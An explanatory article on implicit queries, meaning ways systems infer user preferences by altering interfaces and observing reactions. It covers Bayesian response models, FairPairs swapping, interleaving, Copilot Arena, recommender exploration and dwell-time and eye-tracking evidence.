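# Implicit queries: learning what users prefer by changing an interface and watching what they do

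## What an implicit query is

An implicit query is a change that a designer makes to what a person sees or can do in a computer system, to get evidence about the person's preferences from their reaction instead of by asking. The idea belongs to preference elicitation, the part of artificial intelligence and decision theory that studies how a system acting for someone can find out what that person wants.

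For example, a news site might carry long investigative articles near the bottom of its front page, where one regular reader has never opened any of them. The site puts a long article at the top for a single visit, then returns the page to normal. She may open the article and stay for ten minutes, open it and leave at once, or scroll past. Her response gives the site some evidence about whether she values long reporting, without anyone asking her. Part of that evidence is her dwell time, which is how long she stays on an item or page.

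### The basic terms

Decision theorists represent what a person wants by a utility function, u, a set of numbers that say how much she values each possible outcome. The notation here follows the computer scientist Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, who scales the numbers from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model for choosing steps in sequence when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is u.) If the system takes decision d, each outcome s follows with some probability Pr_d(s), and the expected utility of the decision is the weighted average

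EU(d, u) = Σ_s Pr_d(s) · u(s).

The best decision is the one with the highest expected utility, but the system has no access to u. It works instead with a belief, P(u), a probability distribution over the utility functions the user might have. A query, q, is a step that the system takes to obtain a response, r, from the user. The response model, Pr(r | q, u), is the assumed probability of each response, given what the system showed or asked and given the user's utility function. Once the response is in, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

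P(u | r) = Pr(r | q, u) · P(u) / Σ_u′ Pr(r | q, u′) · P(u′),

with an integral in place of the sum where the possible utility functions form a continuum.

Suppose, to apply the rule to invented numbers, that the site's model includes only two utility functions, one for a reader who values long reporting and one for a reader who doesn't, and that the first has a starting probability of 30%. With the long article at the top, a reader who values long reporting would open it and stay with probability 0.6, and a reader who doesn't would do so with probability 0.15. If the reader opens it and stays, the probability that she values long reporting rises to 0.18/0.285, or about 63%. If she does anything else, it falls to about 17%.

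The model includes the 0.15 to account for position bias, the tendency of people to open things at the top of a page partly because they are at the top. A related quantity is the examination probability, the chance that a user looks at a given place on the screen. A site that left these out of its model would treat every click on the top article as a sign of interest in the article itself.

Many preferences concern a whole course of action, and for these the usual model is the Markov decision process, in which a person moves from state to state by choosing actions. A reward function, R(s), gives the utility that she attaches to each state (some versions attach it to each action as well). A policy, π(s), is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and a trajectory is one run of states and actions that comes from following a policy. On the news site the states could be pages, the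 actions links, and a trajectory one morning's reading. The value of following a policy from state s includes what comes later,

V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s, π(s), s′) · V^π(s′),

where P(s, π(s), s′) is the chance that the chosen action leads to s′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reader will put up with a dull index page to reach a good article. Her visit to the index page therefore fits many different reward functions, including some in which she dislikes it.

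### Asking, watching, and changing something first

The most obvious way to learn what someone wants is a direct query, a question about preferences that the user knowingly answers. The classic form is the standard gamble, in which the system offers the user a choice between some outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability l and the worst with probability 1 − l. If she prefers the certain outcome and answers without error, its utility to her is at least l.

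Few people can answer many questions of this sort. Boutilier's course slides, *2534 Lecture 3* (2014), list three problems with the classical method: it involves too many numbers to assess, demands unreasonable precision, and uses outcomes too complex to compare whole. He also cites Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiment, which showed that wording affects people's answers. Participants considered a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% took the certain option. When the experimenters described the same two programmes by the number who would die, 78% preferred the gamble. Ordinary rating buttons avoid the lotteries, but Kelly and Teevan point out in *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference* that the buttons still give the user extra work for a benefit she may not see.

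Passive observation doesn't inconvenience the reader. The system leaves the environment as it is, records what she does, and treats a choice as evidence that she liked the chosen option at least as well as the others on offer. Its weakness is that how much it learns depends on which options are on offer and where they appear. Suppose the long article stays near the bottom, where a reader who values long reporting would open it and stay on 4% of visits, and a reader who doesn't would do so on 1%. Opening it there would be as strong a sign as opening it at the top, since the ratio between the two kinds of reader is four to one in both places. But given the site's 30% estimate that she values long reporting, this would happen on about 2% of visits, compared with 28.5% if the article were at the top. A visit on which she doesn't open it lowers the estimate only to 29.4%. If visits are independent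 of one another, the site would need about 25 such visits to learn as much as it does from one visit on which she passes over the article at the top. If the site never shows her long articles, it can't learn from her choices whether she would open them, however many times she visits.

An implicit query removes that obstacle because the system chooses what the user can react to. In his lecture slides, Boutilier lists it directly after passive observation among ways to interact with a user, and calls it "active, but indirect assessment". His example is a web page with k links that a program generates on the spot, together with an assumed probability that a user with utility function u follows each link.

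Changing the interface helps even more, compared with only watching, when the goal is to learn a reward function. Many different reward functions could explain why someone always takes the same route through a site, and watching her take it a hundred more times won't narrow them down. The size of a preference is especially hard to infer by watching. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) gives the example of a car buyer who won't be swayed by five dollars off the price. A seller who knows only the relative sizes of her preferences, and not what they are worth in money, might offer her exactly that discount. Varying the discount and watching how she responds would start to show the seller what they are worth.

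If the reader in the example has no interest in long reporting, the query gives her a worse front page for one visit. In Boutilier's model, each query has a cost, which is subtracted from its expected value of information, the amount the query is expected to improve the system's later decision. The reader's reaction also doesn't settle her considered preference, which is what she would endorse on reflection. She might read about a scandal for ten minutes and afterwards wish the site had not offered the story.

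### Where the idea comes from

One source of the idea is decision theory. Boutilier's 2002 paper uses the terms "query" and "response" throughout, but a footnote broadens them to cover implicit queries, since "any interaction with a user can provide (noisy) information about her utility function". The mathematics requires only a set of possible responses and a probability for each, so the user need not know that she has been asked anything. The paper then concentrates on standard gambles with yes-or-no answers, so it shows that the formal framework can include implicit queries but not how well they work. A later talk, *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features* (Boutilier, 2009), takes a similarly broad view and describes elicitation as a loop. The system starts from its beliefs about the user's utility function u, asks a question or "propose[s] some interaction", observes the response,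 updates its beliefs, and repeats until a stopping condition holds. It then recommends the best decision given what it has learned.

Zhang and Parkes's method, active indirect elicitation, learns a person's reward function by changing the environment, in their case through incentives, and observing the new behaviour. An interested party, such as a teacher or an online retailer, can alter limited aspects of the environment in which someone else acts, but can't dictate the actions. Zhang and Parkes assume that the interested party can't ask direct questions, and they argue that questions would work badly anyway. A person can't easily report the reward of a single state when the states depend on one another. She can't rank policies either, because there are far too many and she has explicitly considered few of them. Questions are also intrusive. Economists had long inferred preferences from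 choices, which they call revealed preference, but Zhang and Parkes describe those techniques as typically passive, because economists apply them to behaviour in a fixed environment and don't try to generate new evidence. In 2008 they wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied active indirect elicitation before.

They want to know the reward function in order to steer the person, whereas the news site, as described, is meant to serve the reader. In this paper they steer towards a particular policy, and in a companion paper, Zhang and Parkes's *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, towards whatever behaviour is worth most to the interested party. The same change to a page could serve either purpose. It counts as a query so far as the system uses the reaction to revise a belief about what the user values, so someone who makes the change only to sell more subscriptions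 has not made a query.

The other source of the idea is information retrieval, the study of search. For decades, search systems had improved their results through relevance feedback, in which users marked documents as useful or answered questions about their interests. From the 1990s, researchers looked for substitutes that would spare users this effort. In a 1994 study, Morita and Shinoda had eight people read and rate every article posted to their newsgroups for six weeks, some 8,000 articles, and found that people spent longer on the articles they rated as interesting. Kelly and Teevan summarise that study in a bibliography of thirty papers, 18 of which they classify as work on how people select and view whole documents. They find this unsurprising, since a system can easily record which documents a user selects and how long the user views each one.

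Implicit queries take their kinds of data, such as clicks and viewing times, from this tradition. Its researchers also warned early on that a document can be on display for longer than anyone spends reading it. But they mostly did not change the interface deliberately to see how users would respond. Kelly and Teevan describe implicit feedback as watching users' natural interactions with a system, which is passive observation in the sense above.

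### A/B tests, and another use of the phrase

Websites often change their pages and record how visitors react, usually in A/B tests. The site randomly assigns visitors to one of two versions and compares the averages. Suppose 10% of visitors open the long article under version A and 12% under version B. The site keeps B, and that may be enough for its purposes. But the two extra points could come from a slight shift in everybody's behaviour, or from a small group of devoted readers while everyone else finds the page a little worse. The test shows which version does better on the chosen measure across a population. An implicit query is meant to find out what a particular user values, which requires a response model to infer the user's utility function from the click.

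Implicit queries and A/B tests share many methods. Kelly and Teevan sort the papers they review by whether the research deals with individuals or groups, but note that many systems built to serve an individual rely on analysis of a group. For instance, a system might use the average of many people's reading times to set the threshold for a "long" one. Similarly, a site could run an A/B test on thousands of visitors to learn how often people open whatever is at the top, then use the result in the response model with which it interprets one reader's click.

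The phrase "implicit query" has an older, different meaning in search research, where it refers to a search that a program generates from what someone is doing. Czerwinski, Dumais and colleagues (1999), in *Visualizing Implicit Queries For Information Management and Retrieval*, used it for similarity measures that highlighted a user's stored web pages when they resembled the page she had selected. Dumais, Cutrell and colleagues (2004), in *Implicit Queries (IQ) for Contextualized Search*, demonstrated an email plug-in at Microsoft Research that picked out the important words in a message as the user read or wrote it, using a standard formula that favours words frequent in the message and rare elsewhere. The plug-in then searched the user's own mail, calendar, files and web pages for those words and listed the results in a sidebar. In this report, an implicit query is a question put to the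 user that she answers through her activity, rather than a search generated from that activity.

### Why critiques belong to the same problem

A person can also reveal preferences by objecting to a plan. Boutilier's lecture slides describe a company that buys from several suppliers through an auction. Software finds the cheapest way to divide the business, at $57,500, but the buyer objects that one supplier, Joe, gets too much of it. The software then limits Joe's share and finds a division that costs $62,000. If the buyer accepts it, she has shown that the change is worth at least $4,500 to her. In practice, she may repeat this process hundreds of times. A direct query would have asked how much she would pay to reduce Joe's share by one per cent, and Boutilier notes that people find such trade-offs hard to quantify.

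A critique is something the user offers knowingly, so it isn't an implicit query. The two are related because neither requires her to state numerical utilities. In both cases she reacts to something concrete, whether a rearranged page or a proposed plan, and the system has to infer the utilities that would explain her reaction. Both also raise the same questions about the response model, such as how often people object to a step they would really have accepted, or fail to object to a bad one.

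Boutilier's slides pair the two methods for COACH, a system that prompts people with Alzheimer's disease. Its reward function has to represent the preferences of patients and caregivers, which are to be learned through "indirect assessment (observation, policy critique)". The slides don't include an argument for the pairing, but one is that direct questions would be hard to answer. A patient may be unable to answer questions about gambles, and a caregiver would struggle to say how much worse a needless prompt is than a late one. But someone can watch how the patient responds to a prompt, and the caregiver can review the system's proposed actions and say which prompt should have waited.

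## Choosing what to change in the interface

A designer can change the order in which items appear, which items appear at all, how much the page shows about each one, or how much effort it takes to see more. The news site changed the order when it put a long article at the top for one visit. Changing the order mainly shows how an item compares with its neighbours. Adding an item the site would normally leave out can reveal an interest the reader has had no chance to express. Removing detail can show which details she relies on. If she opens far more stories once the site takes the reporters' names off the front page, she may have been choosing by reporter. If she has to click for a summary that used to appear automatically, her clicks show which stories she thinks are worth the effort, but the designer can no longer see her milder interests.

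### What makes a change informative

A change gives the system evidence only if people with different preferences react to it differently. In Bayes' rule, Pr(r | q, u) has to differ between at least two of the utility functions in the system's model. Suppose the site leads with a story about a flood in a reader's town, and 95% of readers open it whether or not they value long reporting. The two probabilities cancel, so the site's estimate of the probability that she values long reporting stays at 30%. If the site had put the long article at the top, the estimate would have moved to 63% if she opened it or 17% if she didn't.

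The site should also choose at random which users get the change or, with a single user, which of her visits include it. If an editor instead promotes long articles on Sundays, when people have more time to read, the site could mistake the effect of free time for a preference for long articles. Ranking software causes a similar problem if it promotes long articles only to readers it predicts will like them, because those readers would have behaved differently anyway. Random assignment makes Sundays and keen readers about equally common with and without the change.

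A coin toss doesn't help if the change alters two things at once. If the long article also gets a large photograph whenever it goes to the top, the site's operators can't tell whether the article or the photograph attracted the reader.

### Swapping neighbouring results

Search engines show most clearly why a system might need to change something before it can learn from clicks. Suppose a user skips the first two results and clicks the third. One natural reading is that she prefers the third to the two above it. Radlinski and Joachims point out in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* that preferences gathered this way always oppose the order on the screen. Reversing the whole ranking would satisfy every one of them, so they are hard to use for improving it.

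Their solution, which they published in 2006, is a procedure called FairPairs:

1. The search engine produces its normal ranking, d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on.
2. It tosses a coin to decide how to divide the list into neighbours. The pairs are either (d₁, d₂), (d₃, d₄) and so on, or (d₂, d₃), (d₄, d₅) and so on, with d₁ left alone.
3. It tosses a separate coin for each pair, and on heads it swaps the two results.
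4. It shows the list to the user. If she clicks the lower result in a pair, it records a vote for that result over the one above it.

Without the first coin toss, d₂ and d₃ would never form a pair. No result moves more than one place, so the user sees almost the original ranking.

The comparison between d₃ and d₄ is fair because each gets votes over the other only from searches where it appeared directly below the other, so any disadvantage of the lower position affects both equally. Radlinski and Joachims count clicks on the lower result because eye-tracking studies had found that people usually read down the list. Someone who clicks a result is therefore more likely to have looked at the one just above it than the one just below.

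They prove that the votes favor the more relevant result under two assumptions. The first is that a user's chance of clicking depends on how relevant the results are, not on which documents they are. The second is that making the lower result in a pair more relevant raises its chance of a click by more than making the result above it more relevant would.

The reasoning takes two steps. Let i be more relevant than j, and start from an imaginary pair in which both results are only as relevant as j. Replacing the lower one with i raises the chance of a click on the lower result by some amount, δ_rel. Replacing the upper one with i instead changes that chance by δ_ign, which may be positive or negative. If P_ij is the chance that a user clicks i when it is directly below j, then

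P_ij − P_ji = δ_rel − δ_ign,

and by the second assumption this is greater than zero. With enough searches, the more relevant result therefore gets the higher rate of votes.

Radlinski and Joachims tried the method for about three months on a search engine for arXiv, which then held about 350,000 academic articles. The users, who didn't know about the experiment, entered 44,399 queries. Nobody had judged how relevant the results were, so the researchers assumed that the fiftieth result for a query would on average be worse than the first few, and had the software swap it with a random result from the top eight. For each of the first five positions, users clicked the lower result in a pair significantly less often when it was the fiftieth result than when the fiftieth result was above it. Putting the fiftieth result above another also made people slightly less likely to click the one below,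 perhaps because they gave up on the list. So δ_ign was positive, but much smaller than δ_rel, as the second assumption requires.

For the top three results, taken together, the votes could separate results that the engine had ranked next to each other, which is a harder test than telling the fiftieth result from the third. But users see only a summary before they click, so a document with a misleadingly attractive summary gets votes it doesn't deserve, and one that they already know may lose votes. Also, only neighbouring results swap places, so the fiftieth would never be compared with the third unless the engine inserted it specially, as it did in the experiment.

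FairPairs also pools the votes of everyone who searches for the same thing. The news site could apply it to one reader by counting only her votes, but it would need many visits. Suppose the page has one pair, a long story and a short one, and she opens the lower story on 6% of visits when it is the long one and on 4% when it is the short one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the site would need about 1,900 visits with each arrangement, which would take about ten years if she visited once a day.

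### Merging two rankings

A company that has built a new ranking usually wants to know whether people prefer it as a whole to the old one. Interleaving tests this by merging the two rankings into one list and seeing which ranking contributed the results that people click. *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?* (Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims, 2008) introduced team-draft interleaving, which works like two captains picking teams. In each round, a coin flip decides which ranking goes first. The software adds that ranking's highest result that isn't already in the list, then does the same for the other ranking, and records which ranking each result came from.

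Suppose ranking A is a, b, c and ranking B is b, d, a. In the first round A wins the toss and adds a, and B adds b. In the second round B wins the toss and adds d. A's next result would be b, but that is already in the list, so A adds c. The user sees

a (A), b (B), d (B), c (A).

If she clicks b and d, B wins this search by 2 to 0. The tosses could have come out in three other ways, all equally likely. Over many searches, a and b would each be in first place half the time, and c and d would each be in third place half the time, so someone who clicked at random would favour neither ranking.

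Interleaving needs far less data than an A/B test of the two rankings. In tests on the arXiv search engine, Radlinski and colleagues found that paired comparisons reliably showed which ranking was better, but none of eight absolute measures of how people used the results did. Their main explanation, according to the blog post *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008), was that searchers have an easier task when they only have to express a relative preference. Differences between people also matter less when the same person sees results from both rankings. Some experiments suggest that interleaving is 10 to 100 times as efficient as an A/B test, according to *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (2023), although the gain depends on how likely people are to look at each place in the list.

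That saving matters most where people rarely do what the company wants to measure. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, explain that Airbnb's users generally travel only twice a year and may search for days before they book, so an A/B test there takes weeks. Their version of interleaving tosses a single coin at the start, then takes the next result from each ranking in each round. If the two results differ, they form a "competitive pair". If they are the same, the result goes into the list without being assigned to either ranking. The researchers report that interleaving needed about a fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test to reach similar statistical power. Airbnb uses it to pick out promising rankings, which then go on to a full A/B test. Interleaving is also in regular use at Amazon, where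 Bi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Interleaved Online Testing in Large-Scale Systems*, drew on as many as 75 interleaving results from e-commerce search.

Team-draft interleaving can still miss a real difference. Suppose ranking A lists a, b, c, ranking B lists b, c, a, and the user wants only c. B suits her better because it puts c second instead of third. But the first round always fills the top two places with a and b, so c is always third in the merged list, and a coin flip decides which ranking gets credit for a click on it. Over many searches, the two rankings tie. Airbnb's version assigns c to neither ranking, so B still gets no credit. Oosterhuis and de Rijke proved in *Taking the Counterfactual Online* (2020) that the expected outcome of team-draft interleaving can differ from the true difference in click rates. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but say they have not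 seen it cause trouble in practice and that further analysis found its effect on their evaluations negligible.

Like an A/B test, interleaving compares versions across many users and doesn't by itself reveal what a particular person prefers. To learn about one reader, a site could build one ranking for someone who values long reporting and another for someone who doesn't, then show her the two merged. Each click would be evidence for one of the two hypotheses about her. The site would still need a response model to estimate how strong that evidence is, because a reader who values long reporting will sometimes click a short story.

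### Offering two suggestions at once

Copilot Arena, an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, is a newer example of paired comparison. It shows a developer two suggestions for continuing their code, instead of the usual one. The suggestions come from different language models and appear one above the other. The developer presses Tab to accept the top one or Shift-Tab to accept the bottom one, or ignores both and keeps typing. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, count each acceptance as a vote for the model that wrote the suggestion. Over three months they collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users while serving more than 4.5 million suggestions from ten models.

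The software puts the two suggestions in random order, which is necessary because users chose the top one 86% of the time. They took a median of six seconds to choose the top suggestion and nine to choose the bottom one, so they weren't simply hitting the easier key. Random order gives each model the benefit of the top place about equally often, but it doesn't recover the information about users' preferences that is lost when they choose the top suggestion out of habit. Suppose users choose the better of two models 90% of the time when its suggestion is on top and 18% when it is below. On average, the top suggestion still wins 86% of the time, while the better model wins only 54%.

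Chi and colleagues turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard response model for paired choices. It gives each model i a strength β_i, and the chance that i beats j is

p_ij = e^(β_i) / (e^(β_i) + e^(β_j)).

The strengths serve as utilities for developers as a group. The average user cast only about seven votes, far too few to learn one person's taste in code. Pooling votes is risky, though, because what people prefer depends on what they are doing. When the researchers compared votes on front-end and back-end work with votes on algorithm design, 28 of the 90 win rates between models shifted substantially. Only six shifted that much between Python and other languages.

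The developers also tried to change as little else as possible when adding the comparison. The software waits until both suggestions are ready before showing either, so that people don't choose one just because it appeared first. But the longer wait makes people less likely to accept either suggestion. The developers cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds by choosing faster pairs of models more often.

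Copilot Arena is only partly an implicit query as defined here. Developers accept a suggestion to get on with their work, but they have installed a tool for comparing models, and after each vote it shows them which models they were choosing between. Interleaving fits the definition better, since a searcher can click through a merged list without knowing that it combines two rankings.

### Showing people what they would not normally see

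Recommender systems, which pick videos, products or articles for each user, can miss an interest in the same way as the news site that never shows its reader a long article. In this field, "exploring" means showing people some items that the system wouldn't otherwise pick, partly to see what they do.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a large experiment of this kind that arose from a campaign with another purpose. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. When a treated user opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the software added a fixed bonus to the ranking scores of the reminder clips until the user had been shown one. The researchers analysed a sample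 of 100,000 treated and 100,000 untreated users. About 18% of the treated users received a reminder during the campaign, compared with about 2% of the untreated users.

The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher across the whole treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. People who never opened the app in those hours showed no effect, as one would expect if the bonus caused the increase.

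Luo and colleagues interpret the campaign as "forced exploration". They think the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content, learned of the interest from those users' reactions to the clips, and adjusted their feeds for weeks afterwards. The random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the extra viewing, but it is much weaker evidence of why. The researchers infer the learning from what the platform recommended later, and those recommendations fit their explanation only partly. If the system had mainly discovered a taste for celebrities, celebrity videos should have gained the most. In the eight weeks after the campaign, however, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations was 0.58% above its normal level, while the share for games was 3.89% higher and astrology's was 3.03% higher.

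Luo and colleagues reply that the categories that gained tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos. That would fit a system that had revised its estimate of users' tastes more broadly. The researchers suggest that platforms could deliberately design such interventions to find hidden preferences. But people who stay up later may also watch different things, which would shift the mix of categories even if the clips had revealed nothing about users' interest in celebrities. A platform could separate these explanations more easily by boosting several unrelated subjects, each for a different random group, and checking whether each group's feed moved towards its own subject.

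### Changing the detail and the effort

Changing how people find out about items can provide more evidence, as can choosing different items. In *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*, Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018) took the first approach and kept the films in their study the same. They drew on information foraging theory, which models people looking for information much as biologists model animals looking for food. In this theory, people follow cues about what might be worth investigating and weigh them against the effort of finding out more.

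The researchers recruited 578 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to choose a film they would like to watch at that moment. The interface resembled a streaming service, with rows of posters that people could page through or filter. Some versions showed only the posters, and others added the title, year, genre and star rating. People could read a plot description by hovering over the poster in some versions and by clicking an information button in others. Each participant chose two films, using two versions that differed in just one of these respects. The software took the films for each choice from a different half of a catalogue of 2,310, and the researchers varied the order of the versions so that practice wouldn't favour either. After they removed people who had rushed, gone idle, reloaded the page or given their own final choice a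 low rating, 444 valid responses remained.

Afterwards the participants rated how much they wanted to see a selection of the films, from 1 to 7. Films over which they had hovered for less than half a second did no better than films they had never been shown. Hovers of one to two seconds went with ratings of about 4, the middle of the scale. Films that people had clicked on, or hovered over for at least two seconds, had higher ratings, with no significant difference between the two. The researchers therefore counted clicks and long hovers as positive feedback. The average number of these events per session was higher when hovering was enough to open a description:

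| Shown with each film | Click for more | Hover for more | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster only | 3.34 | 4.93 | 48% |
| Poster and details | 3.59 | 4.89 | 36% |

Schnabel and colleagues report increases of 32% and 27%, which match the differences divided by the larger figure in each row instead of the smaller. Both increases were statistically significant. People didn't take longer to decide or look through more films, so the extra events didn't come from longer browsing. They preferred hovering to clicking and found it less demanding.

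The events may not mean the same thing in both versions. In the click version, resting the pointer on a poster for two seconds does nothing. In the hover version, it opens a description, which the person presumably reads with the pointer still in place. Someone who is only mildly curious might not bother to click but will hover. If that explains the rise, the films that get long hovers should be less interesting, and have lower average ratings, in the hover version than in the click version. The researchers compared the average ratings for each type of event and found no significant difference between versions.

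That result weakens the worry but doesn't rule it out. Each comparison included only about 110 people, so a modest fall in the ratings could have gone unnoticed. The researchers had also excluded everyone who rated their final choice 3 or lower, which removed some of the people whose behaviour and stated preferences disagreed most. A better test would be to train a recommender on the data from each version and see which one better predicted the films people chose later. Schnabel and colleagues used the number of events and the ratings as substitutes for this test.

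Participants clearly preferred the versions with more detail, and 35% of those who compared the two mentioned that they liked having the star rating. But the versions with less detail produced more hovers. Where hovering opened the description, hovers of more than half a second rose from 8.55 to 11.09 per session when the details were removed. Positive feedback events rose only from 3.72 to 4.27, which wasn't statistically significant. Most of the additional hovers were short, and probably came from people checking a film's rating or genre before moving on. Schnabel and colleagues see some advantage for machine learning in showing less detail. On these figures the advantage looks small, because short hovers go with middling or low ratings.

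## Reading clicks, links followed and time spent

After a site changes its page, its evidence of the user's reaction is a log of which links she followed, how far she scrolled and when she left. Quite different reactions can produce the same log, so whoever builds the response model needs to know what else causes each kind of behaviour and how often that behaviour has matched what people said they wanted.

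### Time on a page

For *Inferring User Interest* (2001), Claypool, Brown and colleagues built a web browser that recorded what people did on each page and collected their rating of it. More than 70 people used it to view more than 2,000 pages. They tended to give higher ratings to pages where they stayed longer and scrolled more, but their mouse clicks didn't help predict the ratings. Those were clicks on a page that was already open, so the result doesn't show whether choosing one link over another indicates a preference. Claypool and colleagues also warn that stopping to enter a rating can change how people browse, so collecting ratings may have affected the behavior the browser recorded.

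Later studies disagreed about reading time. Joachims, Granka and colleagues review two of them in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007). In 2005, Fox and colleagues found that reading time predicted the relevance of a search result well when they combined it with other measures, such as how the user left the results page. But Kelly and Belkin's *Display time as implicit feedback* (2004), which followed seven people's ordinary searching and browsing for fourteen weeks, found that reading time on its own didn't indicate relevance, because it varied so much between people and between tasks. Seven people is a small sample, but they did many kinds of task over the fourteen weeks, whereas most earlier studies had kept to a single domain such as news. This difference in the range of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. The newsgroup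 readers in Morita and Shinoda's 1994 study were all doing roughly the same thing, so differences in their reading times had fewer causes besides interest in the articles.

Article length alone makes a single time threshold unworkable. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs just over a minute for a 300-word news item and 12 minutes for a 3,000-word investigation. If the site treats three minutes as a sign of interest, she can finish the short item without reaching the threshold, or reach it on the long one and give up a quarter of the way through. People spend longer on a confusing tax guide than on a clear one. Someone who opens an article to check a date may have all she wants after ten seconds. If a reader takes a phone call while the page is open, the log looks the same as if she had been reading the whole time.

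Designers can set different time thresholds for different situations. White and Kelly (2006) tested four algorithms that used display time to estimate whether a document was relevant. *Personalizing Information Retrieval Using Task Features* reports that adjusting the threshold to the person's task improved the results. A website seldom knows the reader's task, but it knows what kind of item she opened. LinkedIn's search engine for posts counts a "long dwell" when someone spends more than a set number of seconds on a post, and the number depends on the type of post. *Introducing Semantic Capability in LinkedIn's Content Search Engine* (2024) explains that the developers preferred time to likes and comments because searchers hesitate to react to old posts or to posts by people they don't know.

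Even a well-chosen threshold doesn't show whether the visit went well. In the mathematical model in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026), a user may stop at the same scroll depth because she has found what she wanted or because she has seen enough to know that the page isn't for her. A later purchase or completed booking helps to distinguish the two cases. A news site has fewer such events, but it could check whether the reader saves the article or opens another by the same reporter.

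### Correcting for length

Short videos show the problem of length clearly. Suppose someone watches 30 seconds of a one-minute video and 9 seconds of a ten-second one. She watched the first for longer but completed a larger share of the second (90% against 50%), so the two measures disagree about which she liked better. If people typically watch 20 seconds of the longer video and 9 of the shorter, then she watched only the first for longer than usual.

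Several recent methods make comparisons of this sort. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) compares each watch time with the range that is usual for that user and that item. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, describe a more elaborate version for YouTube Shorts. Their model predicts each possible reaction k, such as finishing the video, liking it or disliking it, by adding two numbers:

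ℓ_k = b_k + δ_k.

The baseline, b_k, depends only on the video's length, the user's general habits and the circumstances of the session. The other term, δ_k, can use everything the system knows about the user and the video. The researchers train the baseline separately, so that δ_k mainly learns what the baseline couldn't predict. The model builds δ_k from three scores, which measure how much people watch, how readily they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. The ranking omits the score for how readily people respond, because someone's readiness to press buttons isn't evidence of what she likes.

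The correction seems to work as Chang and colleagues intended. Predicted watch time rises with video length, while the watching score used in the ranking stays roughly flat. The new model predicted likes and dislikes better than the previous system but was slightly worse at predicting whether people would finish a video. The researchers think this is because the old system benefited from the fact that people finish short videos more often. In a 14-day A/B test, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. However, the test replaced the whole scoring model, so the correction for length may account for only part of the gain. The researchers also don't explain how they measure enjoyment.

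Correcting reading time for article length can also hide a reader's preference for long reporting. This happens if the news site compares her time on a long article with her own usual time on long articles, because that baseline already includes the preference. The preference still shows if the site compares her time with other people's time on articles of that length.

Text written by a language model raises similar difficulties. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tracked people's gaze and mouse movements as they read AI responses. When two responses appeared side by side, people read the left one faster, and with longer responses they spent more of their time near the beginning. Comparing raw reading times would therefore confuse preference with layout. Clicks are also harder to interpret when a search engine puts an AI-written summary above its results, because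 people have no reason to click if the summary answers their question. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) sets out to predict satisfaction with these summaries by combining how users view the summary, how they view the results, what they click, and what they search for next.

### What people look at before they click

A click log records what someone clicked but not what she considered and rejected. To find out, Joachims and colleagues tracked the eyes of Cornell students while they used Google to answer ten questions. For five, the students had to find a particular page, such as the route map for Greyhound buses, and for the other five, a fact, such as where New York's tallest mountain is. The researchers recruited 34 students for the first phase and got usable eye data from 29. They counted a result as viewed if the student's gaze rested on its summary at least once,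 since people take in little while their eyes are moving.

The students generally read from the top down. They looked at the first two results almost equally often, but clicked the first far more. They looked at lower results less often, with another drop after the fifth or sixth, where most students had to scroll. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74% of the time. They had looked at the result just below a click only about half the time. So someone who clicks a result has probably seen any she skipped above it, but may not have seen those below it.

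In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned 22 new students to see Google's results in their normal order, with the top two swapped, or with the whole list reversed. They got usable eye-tracking data from 16. Software between the student's computer and Google made the changes, and no student suspected anything. Judges also ranked the results by how promising their summaries looked.

If the students had ignored the order and gone only by relevance, the more relevant of the top two results would have had the same share of clicks whichever place it was in. It didn't:

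| Order shown | Result the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

The difference was statistically significant in both conditions (p = 0.003). Joachims and colleagues call this "trust bias", and suggest that people click the first result partly because they trust Google to have put the best one there. If so, a search engine that learns from those clicks is partly learning to reproduce its own ranking.

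The eye-tracking data allow an explanation other than trust. In the first phase, students who clicked the first result had looked at the second beforehand only 57% of the time. In the other cases, some may have found the first result good enough and clicked it before reading on. Trust and stopping early both give the first result more clicks. The response model would need a different form for each, because trust affects what people do after looking at both results, whereas people who stop early don't look at the second before clicking.

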